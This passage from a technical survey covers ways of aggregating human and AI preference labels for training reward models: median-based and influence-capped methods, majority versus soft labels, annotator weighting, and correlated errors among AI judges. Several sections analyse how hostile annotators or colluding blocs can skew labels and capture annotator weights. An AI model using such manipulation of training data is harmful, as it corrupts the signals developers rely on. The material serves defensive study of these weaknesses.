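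The restriction requires the models' average features to fill a box. Training can then set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best model sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative, which is equivalent to a separate yes-or-no vote on each feature. Only the sign of an annotator's weight counts, so she gains nothing by exaggerating if the method has the exact weights. If it has to estimate them, an annotator with a weak preference may exaggerate to stop a chance error from reversing its sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this kind of exaggeration does not weaken their guarantee for the group.

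Because of these errors the method is only approximately strategyproof. Apart from constants and logarithms, an annotator can gain at most

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

where κ is larger if the pairs she labels reveal little about some of the features. Four times as many labels halve the possible gain.

The box assumption is demanding, since real features constrain each other. A model can't make an answer both very short and very thorough. Suppose it must choose between a short answer and a thorough one, and three annotators value them as follows:

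| | Short answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 |
| Carla | 6 | 8 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |

The thorough answer wins, as Ben and Carla would like. But if Ana claims to value the short answer at 10, its median rises to 6 and it wins. Exaggerating works again, even though the method uses medians.

### What a median gives up

Like a majority vote, a median does not reflect how strongly people feel. If 60 per cent of annotators have a weight of −1 on some feature and 40 per cent have a weight of +4, the median is −1 but the mean is +1.

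This example also undermines the guarantee of Kleine Buening and colleagues that their method approaches the best model for the group. They bound its loss by a sum of two terms, which, leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, are

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

The first term comes from a lemma that the median approaches the mean as the number of annotators grows. The lemma requires only that extreme weights are rare. The 60–40 example meets that condition because it has no extreme weights, but its median stays 2 below its mean however many annotators there are. The guarantee therefore needs another condition, such as preferences spread symmetrically around the mean.

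Because of the second term, large groups require many labels. With ten features and 100 annotators, reducing that term to 0.1 takes about ten million labels from each annotator.

A median also fails against a group that controls most of the reports, for the same reason that annotator filters fail once half the annotators are adversarial. When honest annotators are divided, a much smaller group can change the result. If 55 honest annotators want shorter answers and 45 want longer ones, adding 11 annotators who all demand longer answers reverses the median, even though they are only about a tenth of the new total.

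Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study a setting in which taking the median does not keep annotators honest. Annotators work in rounds and report a probability that one answer is better than the other. They care about their own influence over time, not about the final model. The median is one annotator's report, so each annotator wants it to be hers. In equilibrium, they all report the same number, which can be anything between 0 and 1 and need not match what any of them believes. This does not contradict the result of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose annotators want a particular model and gain nothing from being the median.

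Hao and Duan instead adjust each annotator's weight after every round, once customers have used the model and shown which answer they prefer. The new weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,(1-\alpha\,\times\,\text{average squared error})$$

where α sets the size of the adjustment. An annotator who believes that customers will prefer A with probability 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, but 0.30 if she exaggerates to 1. With five annotators and 100 rounds, their formula sets α to about 0.12. If her belief is accurate, exaggerating in every round leaves her with about a third of the weight that honesty would have earned. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends the setting to crowd workers who seek either influence or payment.

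The scheme rewards annotators for predicting customers' choices, so it needs customers whose choices the developer trusts. If customers are persuaded by confident errors, annotators who predict this gain weight. An annotator who cares about how the model behaves may also accept a lower weight later to shift the result now.

### Capping each person's influence

A developer can also limit how much any one person can change the result, whatever their motives. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) consider the case where each person scores only a few of a very large number of items. They require that removing any one person changes each item's score by at most L. A group of F hostile people can then move a score by at most F × L.

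Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement. If only one person has scored an item, both are equal to her score, however extreme it is. Allouah and colleagues replace the median with the value of z that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_i |z-\theta_i|$$

where θ_i is the score from person i. Without the first term this would be the ordinary median. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the result towards zero, while each person pulls towards her own score with the same force, however far away it is. With L = 0.1, one person who reports 100 moves the score from 0 to only 0.1, and ten such people move it to 1.

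The cap also limits honest people. If everyone agrees that an item deserves a 2, it takes 20 of them to raise its score to 2. A tighter cap therefore requires more people per item. People also use scales differently, so the full algorithm, Mehestan, first converts their scores to a common scale. For four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, Mehestan with L = 0.1 is guaranteed to recover a unanimous opinion only when more than 1,280 people score each item. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In simulations with 150 people and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and improved it when some people were malicious.

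Data for reward models may have only one vote per pair. A cap of 0.1 would then keep every score within 0.1 of zero, losing most of the information honest annotators provide. A cap also limits how much a lie can change the result, but an annotator may still do better by lying than by being honest. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether their system is strategyproof.

### Capping a group's influence

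Kim and colleagues cap the power of groups instead of individuals. They place everyone with the same favourite answer in one group, and let w be its share of the population. However the group's members misreport, the probability that the model gives their favourite must not exceed

$$\gamma_1 w+\gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1>0,\quad \gamma_1+\gamma_2=1$$

In the strictest version, γ₁ is 1, and a group with 20 per cent of the population can get its favourite at most 20 per cent of the time. With γ₁ = 0.5 the limit rises to 60 per cent, so the protection depends heavily on γ₁. Standard RLHF without a drift penalty fails even the weakest version. In the Borda example, one of the three annotators made her favourite win outright by giving two false labels.

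Random dictatorship meets the strictest version, but Kim and colleagues show that a developer cannot implement it from pooled comparisons alone, because populations with different favourites can produce identical comparison data. Their method finds which group sizes are compatible with the data and chooses a model close to those proportions.

Giving groups proportional influence is a better rule for honest groups with different tastes than for attackers. If 5 per cent of annotators are hostile and share a harmful favourite, even the strictest cap allows the model to give that answer one time in twenty. A majority vote between that answer and a safe one would exclude the harmful answer, as long as the other annotators agree that it is harmful.

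## The case for keeping every vote instead of a majority label

The majority label for a pair is the same whether nine annotators split 5–4 or 9–0. Some statisticians would rather train on all nine votes, because in the Bradley-Terry model the split indicates how far apart the two answers' scores are. Others doubt that a developer should pay for nine votes on one pair.

### More votes or more pairs

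Fitting a reward model to many pairs already averages out independent errors. Suppose longer answers are truly better in 55 per cent of pairs, and a developer can afford 9,000 votes from independent annotators, each right with probability p = 0.7. The table shows how clearly the data reveal that longer answers are usually better.

| How the developer spends 9,000 votes | Labels favouring the longer answer | Standard error | Chance that the data point the wrong way |
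|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 pairs, one vote each | 52.0% | 0.5 points | 1 in 14,000 |
| 3,000 pairs, majority of three | 52.8% | 0.9 points | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1,000 pairs, majority of nine | 54.0% | 1.6 points | 1 in 180 |

Taking the majority of nine votes raises the accuracy of each label from 70 to 90 per cent, but leaves the developer with too few pairs to learn from. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) proves a related result for classifiers. With a fixed budget and unlimited unlabelled data, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times if annotator quality exceeds a threshold.

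The example assumes that new pairs are as informative as old ones and cost nothing to produce. In experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no gain, but 290,000 carefully curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Each annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. If an extra vote costs the same, eight more votes on each of those 290,000 pairs would cost between $230,000 and $1.6 million. Repeated votes make more sense when pairs are scarce, such as when a specialist must write each prompt, or in a test set, where each label has to be right by itself.

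### What a majority label leaves out

A developer who already has several votes per pair must still decide whether to keep them all or reduce them to a majority label. Cheng and colleagues assume in their theory that annotators vote independently and that their votes depend on a score, which is a weighted sum of features. The fitted weights can be wrong in their proportions, which distorts the ranking, or in their overall size, which makes the model too confident or too cautious.

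Suppose first that the developer has assumed the right curve linking score gaps to votes. With n votes per item, the variance of the error in the proportions then shrinks as 1/n if the developer keeps every vote, but only as 1/√n with majority labels. Going from 25 votes per item to 100 therefore cuts the variance to a quarter if the developer keeps every vote, but only to a half with majority labels.

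Majority labels are less informative than the individual votes because most of them are predictable. If 75 per cent of annotators prefer answer A, a large panel almost always chooses A, just as it would if 90 per cent preferred it. The label is uncertain only for pairs near an even split, and the share of such pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the panel size. Majority labels lose little information on very noisy tasks, where most pairs are close.

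Majority labels also exaggerate score gaps. If A scores 1 higher than B, about 73 per cent of individual votes favour A, but the majority of a panel of nine favours A 94 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to the panel's majority labels therefore infers a gap of 2.7 instead of 1, and a gap of 6.2 when the true gap is 2. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in their model, this inflation grows with the square root of the number of annotators per comparison. A language model trained on the inflated scores behaves as if the drift penalty were weaker, so the developer could compensate by strengthening the penalty. But the developer cannot recover the true gaps from majority labels alone without knowing how many annotators voted and how their votes depend on the gap.

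Keeping every vote loses its advantage when the assumed curve is wrong. If every annotator clicks at random 10 per cent of the time, even a far better answer gets only 95 per cent of the votes, while the Bradley-Terry curve approaches 100 per cent. If the developer fits every vote despite such a mismatch, extra votes on the same items eventually stop reducing the variance. With majority labels, the variance keeps falling as 1/√n because the label depends mainly on which answer is ahead. The developer can recover the faster rate by first estimating the true curve, or each annotator's reliability, and then refitting the model to every vote.

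The theory behind this robustness assumes that every annotator leans towards the better answer on every item, which excludes both hostile annotators and pairs that mislead most people. On misleading pairs, keeping every vote does less harm than using a majority label, which strengthens the shared error.

Simulations in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) also support keeping every vote. Majority voting inflated a bias that raters shared, and pairwise comparisons scored with the Elo system from chess inflated it less. However, the majority votes judged single items, for example whether a comment is toxic, so some of the difference may come from asking a different question.

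Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on images. A model fitted to every vote was more accurate and better calibrated than one fitted to majority labels on 108 photographs of two similar blue bird species, each with 39 votes. It also did better on 441 everyday images that divided annotators. On the full set of 10,000 images the two methods hardly differed, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80 per cent of them. The tests measured accuracy by how well the model predicted individual votes, so a mistake that most annotators made counted as correct.

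### When a majority label is the better choice

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (*To Aggregate or Not?*, 2022) assume that each item has one correct class and that annotators make independent errors. They compare upper bounds on a classifier's error and conclude that separate votes are better when annotators are few or often wrong, and majority labels are better when annotators are many or usually right.

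A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose each pair has one correct label, and the developer again wants to estimate how often the longer answer is better. The table assumes the true rate is close to 50% and shows how many error-free labels would give as precise an estimate as the votes on 100 pairs.

| Votes on each of 100 pairs | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all kept | 11 | 36 | 84 |
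| Three, majority label | 9 | 32 | 89 |
| Nine, all kept | 27 | 63 | 94 |
| Nine, majority label | 22 | 64 | over 99 |

A majority label discards the losing votes, which are nearly all mistakes when annotators are reliable. With unreliable annotators, however, the winning side of a 2–1 split is often wrong, and the label doesn't show how close the vote was.

The evidence from real annotators is more limited. On the same 10,000 everyday images, where fewer than one vote in ten was wrong, Wei and colleagues found that with 49 votes per image, majority labels gave test accuracy 0.9 to 2 points higher than separate votes did. This is consistent with the result for the 441 images, which Cheng and colleagues had selected because annotators disagreed about them. On another image set, with three votes per image and an error rate of about 18 per cent, separate votes gave 89.8 per cent accuracy and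 majority labels 89.5. Wei and colleagues rank separate votes first on that set, but they found no reliable difference in their significance test.

Either method could be better for preference data. Comparisons have only two possible labels, and majority labels tended to do better on two benchmarks with two classes. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people's error rates on comparisons ranged from 12 to 37 per cent. With three votes per pair, majority labels do better at the lower end of that range and separate votes do better at the upper end, according to the calculation above.

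### Soft labels

A soft label uses the vote share as the training target, so a 7–2 vote for A becomes 0.78. If s is A's share and Δ is the amount by which A's score exceeds B's, the loss is

$$-\,s\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-s)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss on the vote share equals the average loss over the nine separate votes, so the two methods are the same when every pair has the same number of votes. Training widens the reward gap only until the predicted probability matches the share, which for a share of 0.78 means a gap of 1.25.

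The separate votes that Wei and colleagues tested were soft labels in this sense, so their tests also show how added noise affects soft labels. On one of the two-class benchmarks, the researchers gave each simulated annotator a 40 per cent error rate. With three votes per item, soft labels scored 68.3 per cent and majority labels 65.8. With 15 votes, majority labels scored higher, at 68.5 per cent compared with 64.5 for soft labels. The data set has only 1,000 items, so chance may explain part of these differences.

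A vote share from three annotators is crude, since it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a language task with 100 human judgements per item. About 10 annotators were enough for a model to match the distribution of votes, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. When every label was softened by the same amount, the model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.64 when the soft labels came from the actual votes.

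*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) adapts DPO by multiplying the reward gap inside the loss by 2s − 1, where s is the share of votes for the more popular response. This factor is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.11 for a 5–4 split and 0 for a tie, so closely split pairs have little effect on training. The method outperformed DPO with ordinary soft labels, especially when most shares were moderately one-sided. But an AI model supplied the shares, so these tests did not measure how well the method works with votes from a human panel.

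For labels that flip at a known rate ε, the same paper suggests replacing s with (1−ε)s + ε(1−s). With ε = 0.1, a share of 0.9 becomes 0.82. This makes training more cautious but does not undo the flips. The correction for reversed votes described earlier would instead move the share away from 0.5, in this case from 0.9 to 1.

A few hostile votes leave the majority label unchanged on clear pairs but can flip it on close ones, while they shift the soft label somewhat on both. Suppose two of nine annotators always vote for B. If an honest vote would have gone 9–0 for A, it becomes 7–2, so the majority label stays the same and the soft label falls from 1 to 0.78. If an honest vote would have gone 6–3 for A, with both attackers among the six, it becomes 4–5, so the majority label flips to B while the soft label only falls from 0.67 to 0.44.

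### Weighting annotators by their record

A developer who knows who cast each vote can also give reliable annotators more weight. The standard method is one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for clinical records. *DAiSEE* (2016), a data set of videos labelled for how engaged the viewer looks, used it in four steps:

1. Estimate the correct label of each item from the votes, for instance by majority.
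2. Compute each annotator's error rate against those labels.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

For comparisons with shuffled answers, the right weight for an annotator with accuracy p is log(p/(1−p)). The weight is 2.2 at p = 0.9, 0.85 at p = 0.7 and zero at p = 0.5, so one annotator with p = 0.9 outvotes two with p = 0.7. An annotator with p below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so their votes count for the opposite answer.

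Suppose three careful annotators with p = 0.75 and two who click at random label a large number of pairs. The majority of the five is right with probability 0.773. The careful annotators agree with it on 77 per cent of pairs and the random clickers on 64 per cent, since their own votes help to form it. This gives each careful annotator a weight of 1.18 and each clicker 0.58. Any two careful annotators outweigh the third and both clickers, by 2.37 to 2.34, so the careful majority decides every label. In the next round the clickers agree with the labels only half the time, and their weight drops to zero. Accuracy rises to 0.844, which is what the three careful annotators achieve by themselves.

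The method also helps against attackers who act separately. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a simulation with five votes per item from a pool of 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. Dawid-Skene weighting recovered 94.4 per cent of the labels, while majority voting recovered 87.3 per cent. Without the adversaries, the difference was about 3 percentage points. Chhan and colleagues tried a related weighting method on comparisons of simulated robots and found that its advantage over majority voting was largest when annotators' error rates varied widely.

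Weighting votes doesn't help if all annotators are equally reliable, and errors in the estimated weights can do harm. In one such test by Wei and colleagues, with three votes per item and a 20 per cent error rate, a classifier trained on majority labels scored 69 per cent, while one trained on weighted labels scored 59 per cent.

Annotators can be weighted by quality even when each item has only one vote. Khetan estimates an annotator's quality from how often their labels disagree with a model trained on everyone's labels. But if that model has learned a bias that most annotators share, those who don't share it will look careless.

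### How a bloc can take over the weights

Dawid-Skene weighting treats agreement between annotators as evidence of accuracy. This is reasonable if annotators err independently, because inaccurate annotators then seldom agree with others more often than chance, but it fails if some annotators agree for reasons other than accuracy.

Suppose four honest annotators are independently right with probability 0.7, and a bloc of three others always chooses the longer answer, which is the better one half the time. The majority of all seven is right with probability 0.62. Each member of the bloc agrees with that majority on 88 per cent of pairs, and each honest annotator on only 62 per cent. Weighting annotators by this agreement gives each bloc member a weight of 1.95 and each honest annotator 0.51, for totals of 5.9 and 2.0. The bloc then decides every label, and accuracy falls to 0.50. The honest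 annotators now match the labels only half the time, as random clickers would, so they lose all their weight.

The three annotators don't have to collude, since a shared taste for length is enough, and researchers have measured similar failures in panels of AI judges. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested deliberate collusion by adding simulated annotators who all gave the same random label, until half of all labels were malicious. The standard methods lost accuracy on every data set. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) found that a high proportion of inaccurate annotators makes the weights unreliable even in tasks with many possible answers, where annotators who are wrong have more ways to disagree. A comparison has only one wrong answer, so two annotators who are both wrong always agree.

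One remedy is to count a bloc as a single voter. The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sorts annotators into honest and adversarial groups, reduces the adversarial group's votes to one label per item, and combines that label with the honest votes. In the example, the bloc becomes one annotator who is right half the time. Once that annotator's weight drops to zero, the four honest annotators together are right with probability 0.784. This only works if the method correctly identifies which group is adversarial.

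As with the filters described earlier, the votes alone may not reveal that. Chhan and colleagues assume that at least 51 per cent of annotators share an understanding of good behaviour, and they call any minority that consistently disagrees a "cartel", even if its members simply have other goals. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer long answers and 30 per cent prefer short ones. On pairs that differ mainly in length, the minority disagrees with most of the estimated labels, so the method gives its members negative weights and counts their votes for short answers as votes for long ones.

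### Majority labels and majority rule

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend majority labels as a way to make the reward model match majority preferences. If the developer keeps every vote, the reward model ranks answers by the Borda count described earlier, and an answer that wins a majority vote against every other answer may not rank first.

Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3–2. If every vote is counted, A wins six comparisons and B wins seven, because B also beats C by 5–0, so B comes first. With majority labels, A wins two pairs, B one and C none, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that training on majority labels ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. If one answer beats all others by majority, this rule ranks it first.

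They also prove that one vote per pair is enough for the reward model to respect the recorded preferences, and offer this as an explanation for RLHF's success. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's vote. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair in the example, A wins both its comparisons only 36 per cent of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise the labels form a cycle. A real reward model also pools what it learns from similar pairs, so many single votes can act much like a full count.

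In the example, A is the first choice of three annotators and the last choice of two, while B is nobody's last choice. If the annotators differ in taste rather than over a fact, B may be the better compromise. Xiao and colleagues themselves point out that when three annotators prefer one answer and two prefer another, a model that always gives the majority's answer ignores the other two. They consider it more balanced to give the first answer 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, which requires knowing the vote share.

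### What one shared answer costs a minority

Vote shares do not show who disagrees. A 60–40 split may mean that everyone is unsure, or that 60 per cent of people firmly want one answer and 40 per cent firmly want the other. In the second case, a mixture of answers still disappoints many people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user, each of whom gets a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other. Any mixture served to everyone gives an average benefit of 0.5. A model that can tell the types apart gives each its preferred answer, which raises the average to 1.

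They measure such losses by distortion, which is the average benefit from the best fixed mixture of answers divided by the benefit the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1.25 means that people get 80 per cent of what that mixture would give them. Their method, GLHF, trains a model that can see which groups a user belongs to, and the groups may overlap. It needs one comparison per user. With enough comparisons, the distortion in every group is at most about

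$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\lambda}+1}{e^{\lambda}-1}$$

where benefits run from 0 to 1 and λ measures how consistently people choose the answer that benefits them more. The limit is 1.08 at λ = 1 and 2.53 at λ = 5. The guarantee weakens as people become more consistent, because someone who always picks her favourite gives the same label whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. If the groups say nothing about what people want, no method can guarantee a better factor in the worst case. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

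Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. They compared it with Nash learning from human feedback, which ignores groups and looks for one mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. This means the group received about 93 per cent of the benefit of its own best mixture with GLHF, compared with 78 per cent with Nash learning.

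A developer who has kept only majority labels cannot use this method, because it requires a record of each voter's group. It also does not protect a group from attackers who pose as its members. Their votes count as the group's preferences, and a few such accounts can make up a large share of a small group.

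## How often annotators make the same mistakes

The arguments for and against panels use the same mathematics and differ mainly over the correlation between annotators' errors. If the correlation is close to zero, nine votes are worth nearly nine independent votes. At 0.4, they are worth about two, and a tenth vote adds almost nothing. Researchers have measured this correlation more thoroughly for AI judges than for people, because running a model over a thousand items is cheap.

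### Nine AI judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model labelled 1,000 items from MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as the correct answer.

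The average judge was right on 67.5 per cent of items. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same error patterns as the real ones, estimating those patterns separately for items on which people agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. The simulated majority was right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for the real majority.

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-votes formula given earlier, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges.

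Kohli repeated the test on three more datasets. SNLI is a similar task. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two chatbot answers.

| Data | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
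| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' output hardly changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and cut the majority's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

Models from different companies made only slightly less correlated errors than models from the same company, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the seven remaining models were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

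Reweighting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 percentage points, even though Kohli used the answer key to set the weights. Dawid-Skene weighting, which doesn't need an answer key, lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MNLI and raised it by 0.8 on AlphaNLI. Weights chosen to offset the measured correlations did best on RewardBench, at 94.1 per cent, but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2 per cent.

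### Is the panel really no better than one judge?

The comparison with the best single judge understates the benefit of panels, because Kohli used the answer key to identify that judge. A developer without a key would have to guess. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI but was right only 68.3 per cent of the time on MNLI, so a developer who chose it for its SNLI results would have done 3.7 points worse on MNLI than the panel. The panel beat the average judge by 4.5 points, which is a real benefit but a small one for nine times the cost.

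A more serious problem is that the answer keys for MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI come from human panels, so a mistake that most people make counts as the correct answer. The measured correlation could therefore be too low, because errors the judges share with the panel go uncounted, or too high, because all nine judges are marked wrong when they all avoid the panel's mistake.

In Kohli's results, 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong came from the third of items that divided people most, where the human key is least trustworthy. But the finding of roughly two effective votes probably does not depend on that key. On the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes. The RewardBench key, which does not come from a majority of 100 annotators, gave the lowest effective vote count of all.

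### The figures for people

Kohli also reports that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, making them about twice as independent as AI panels. These human panels were simulated. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the distribution of the 100 and treated the annotators as interchangeable. Annotators recruited from one firm or training course could be more alike than such a sample.

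Measuring annotators against their own majority also makes their errors look more independent than they are. Suppose 90 per cent of annotators agree on the label for each item. Scored against the majority label, each annotator is right with probability 0.9 on every item, so their errors are uncorrelated and nine annotators count as nine independent votes. But if the majority is wrong on one item in ten, each annotator is right with probability 0.1 on those items and 0.9 on the rest. The correlation between two annotators' errors is then 0.39, and nine annotators count as 2.2 independent votes.

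That is the same result as for the AI judges, and no one could detect it from the 100 labels. Kohli's comparison shows that people deviate from their own consensus more than AI models do, but not how often the consensus is wrong.

### Correlated errors across many models

Kohli's nine models are a small sample, and most have since been superseded. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two of the 349 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among the 71 models, the figure was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

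Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. If that pattern continues, replacing a panel's members with better models will make each vote more accurate but the votes less independent.

Two judges who both get a comparison wrong always agree, so the important measure is how often both are wrong at once. Kim and colleagues did not focus on this, but their result is still relevant to training. When they used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct wherever it made the same mistake. Such grades would give a language model trained on them no signal to correct the mistakes it shares with its judge.

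Newer models show the same tendency. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a 2026 audit of agreement between models, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Two of the Claude models chose the same wrong answer as GPT-4.1 significantly more often than their general answering habits would explain. The third, Claude Opus 4.7, also did so more often than expected, but that result rests on only 12 questions and could be chance. Both models in a pair were usually confident in the errors they shared, so discarding low-confidence votes would remove few of them.

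### A bias that crowds of people keep

The clearest measurement for people comes from medical images, where experts can supply the correct answer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, asked people to spot cancerous cells, called blasts, in photographs of white blood cells. People searching for something, including airport baggage screeners and radiologists, tend to miss it more often the rarer it is.

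The researchers first reanalysed a laboratory study with university students. When only 10 per cent of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1 per cent of them, and the miss rate rose as the researchers increased the group size from one to seven. Jury theorems predict this when p falls below one half. In almost every other condition, larger groups had fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

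The field experiment involved 290 users of DiagnosUs, a website where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One image in five showed a blast. Users also saw some images with known answers, which gave them feedback and determined their prizes. In one condition, users answered yes or no, and blasts were as rare among the images with feedback as among the others.

Individuals in that condition missed 35 to 40 per cent of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 per cent of the healthy cells. With nine votes per image, false alarms fell below about 3 per cent, but the majority still missed 28 per cent of the blasts. If the errors had been independent and every image equally hard, nine votes would have reduced misses to between 17 and 27 per cent. Voting removed most of the random error but much less of the systematic error. An image classifier trained on the majority labels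 missed 24 per cent of the blasts, slightly fewer than the labels themselves.

Epping and colleagues could reduce the bias because they knew its cause. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, the rates of misses and false alarms were much closer, although blasts were still rare in the images that needed labels. In another condition, users gave probabilities instead of yes or no answers. The researchers used the feedback images to correct each user's probabilities, averaged nine of them, and corrected the average as well. Misses fell to about 9 per cent, with about 3 per cent false alarms. Without the correction to the average, misses stayed at around 55 per cent, so correcting each user separately was not enough.

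Annotators who flag rare harmful chatbot replies work under conditions similar to those in the blood cell task, though the material is very different. A developer could check for the same bias by mixing in replies already known to be harmful or harmless.

### Mistakes in labelling harm

Annotators also misapply the same rules in the same way. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, a 2026 study of safety labels, human annotators were given detailed written definitions of harm. They flagged political criticism of public figures and death threats with no identifiable target because the text looked harmful, without working through the definitions. The study suggests that better training would probably reduce these failures, but that retraining everyone whenever the rules change is too expensive.

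AI annotators disagree with each other less than human annotators do, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are more accurate, because they may share more errors. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, another 2026 study, found that any two AI models gave conflicting safety labels on 10 to 20 per cent of samples. Earlier work had found more disagreement among people.

Careless annotators' errors can also be biased in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They labelled as inconsistent any annotator who often gave very different ratings to prompts with similar meanings. One person rated instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

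The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If their errors had cancelled out, removing these annotators would have had much less effect.

However, the way people use a rating scale could explain part of the lean. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 never contradicts herself, so severe annotators look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Random clicks average 50, which looks permissive if most prompts deserve a higher rating. PluriHarms has no independent answer key, so the changed verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters, not that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

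Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained little of the inconsistency, so they offered no simple way to screen for it. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

### Crowdworkers and experts

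If different groups of annotators have different biases, the label depends on whom the developer hires. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested this on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons. For each one, two crowdworkers and two screened experts chose the better of two answers or called a tie. Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels on 23.6 per cent of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent.

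The second data set, MT-Bench, compares the people who built the benchmark with experts they recruited, so it can't be used to compare crowdworkers with experts. On 246 similarly clear cases, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5 per cent of the time.

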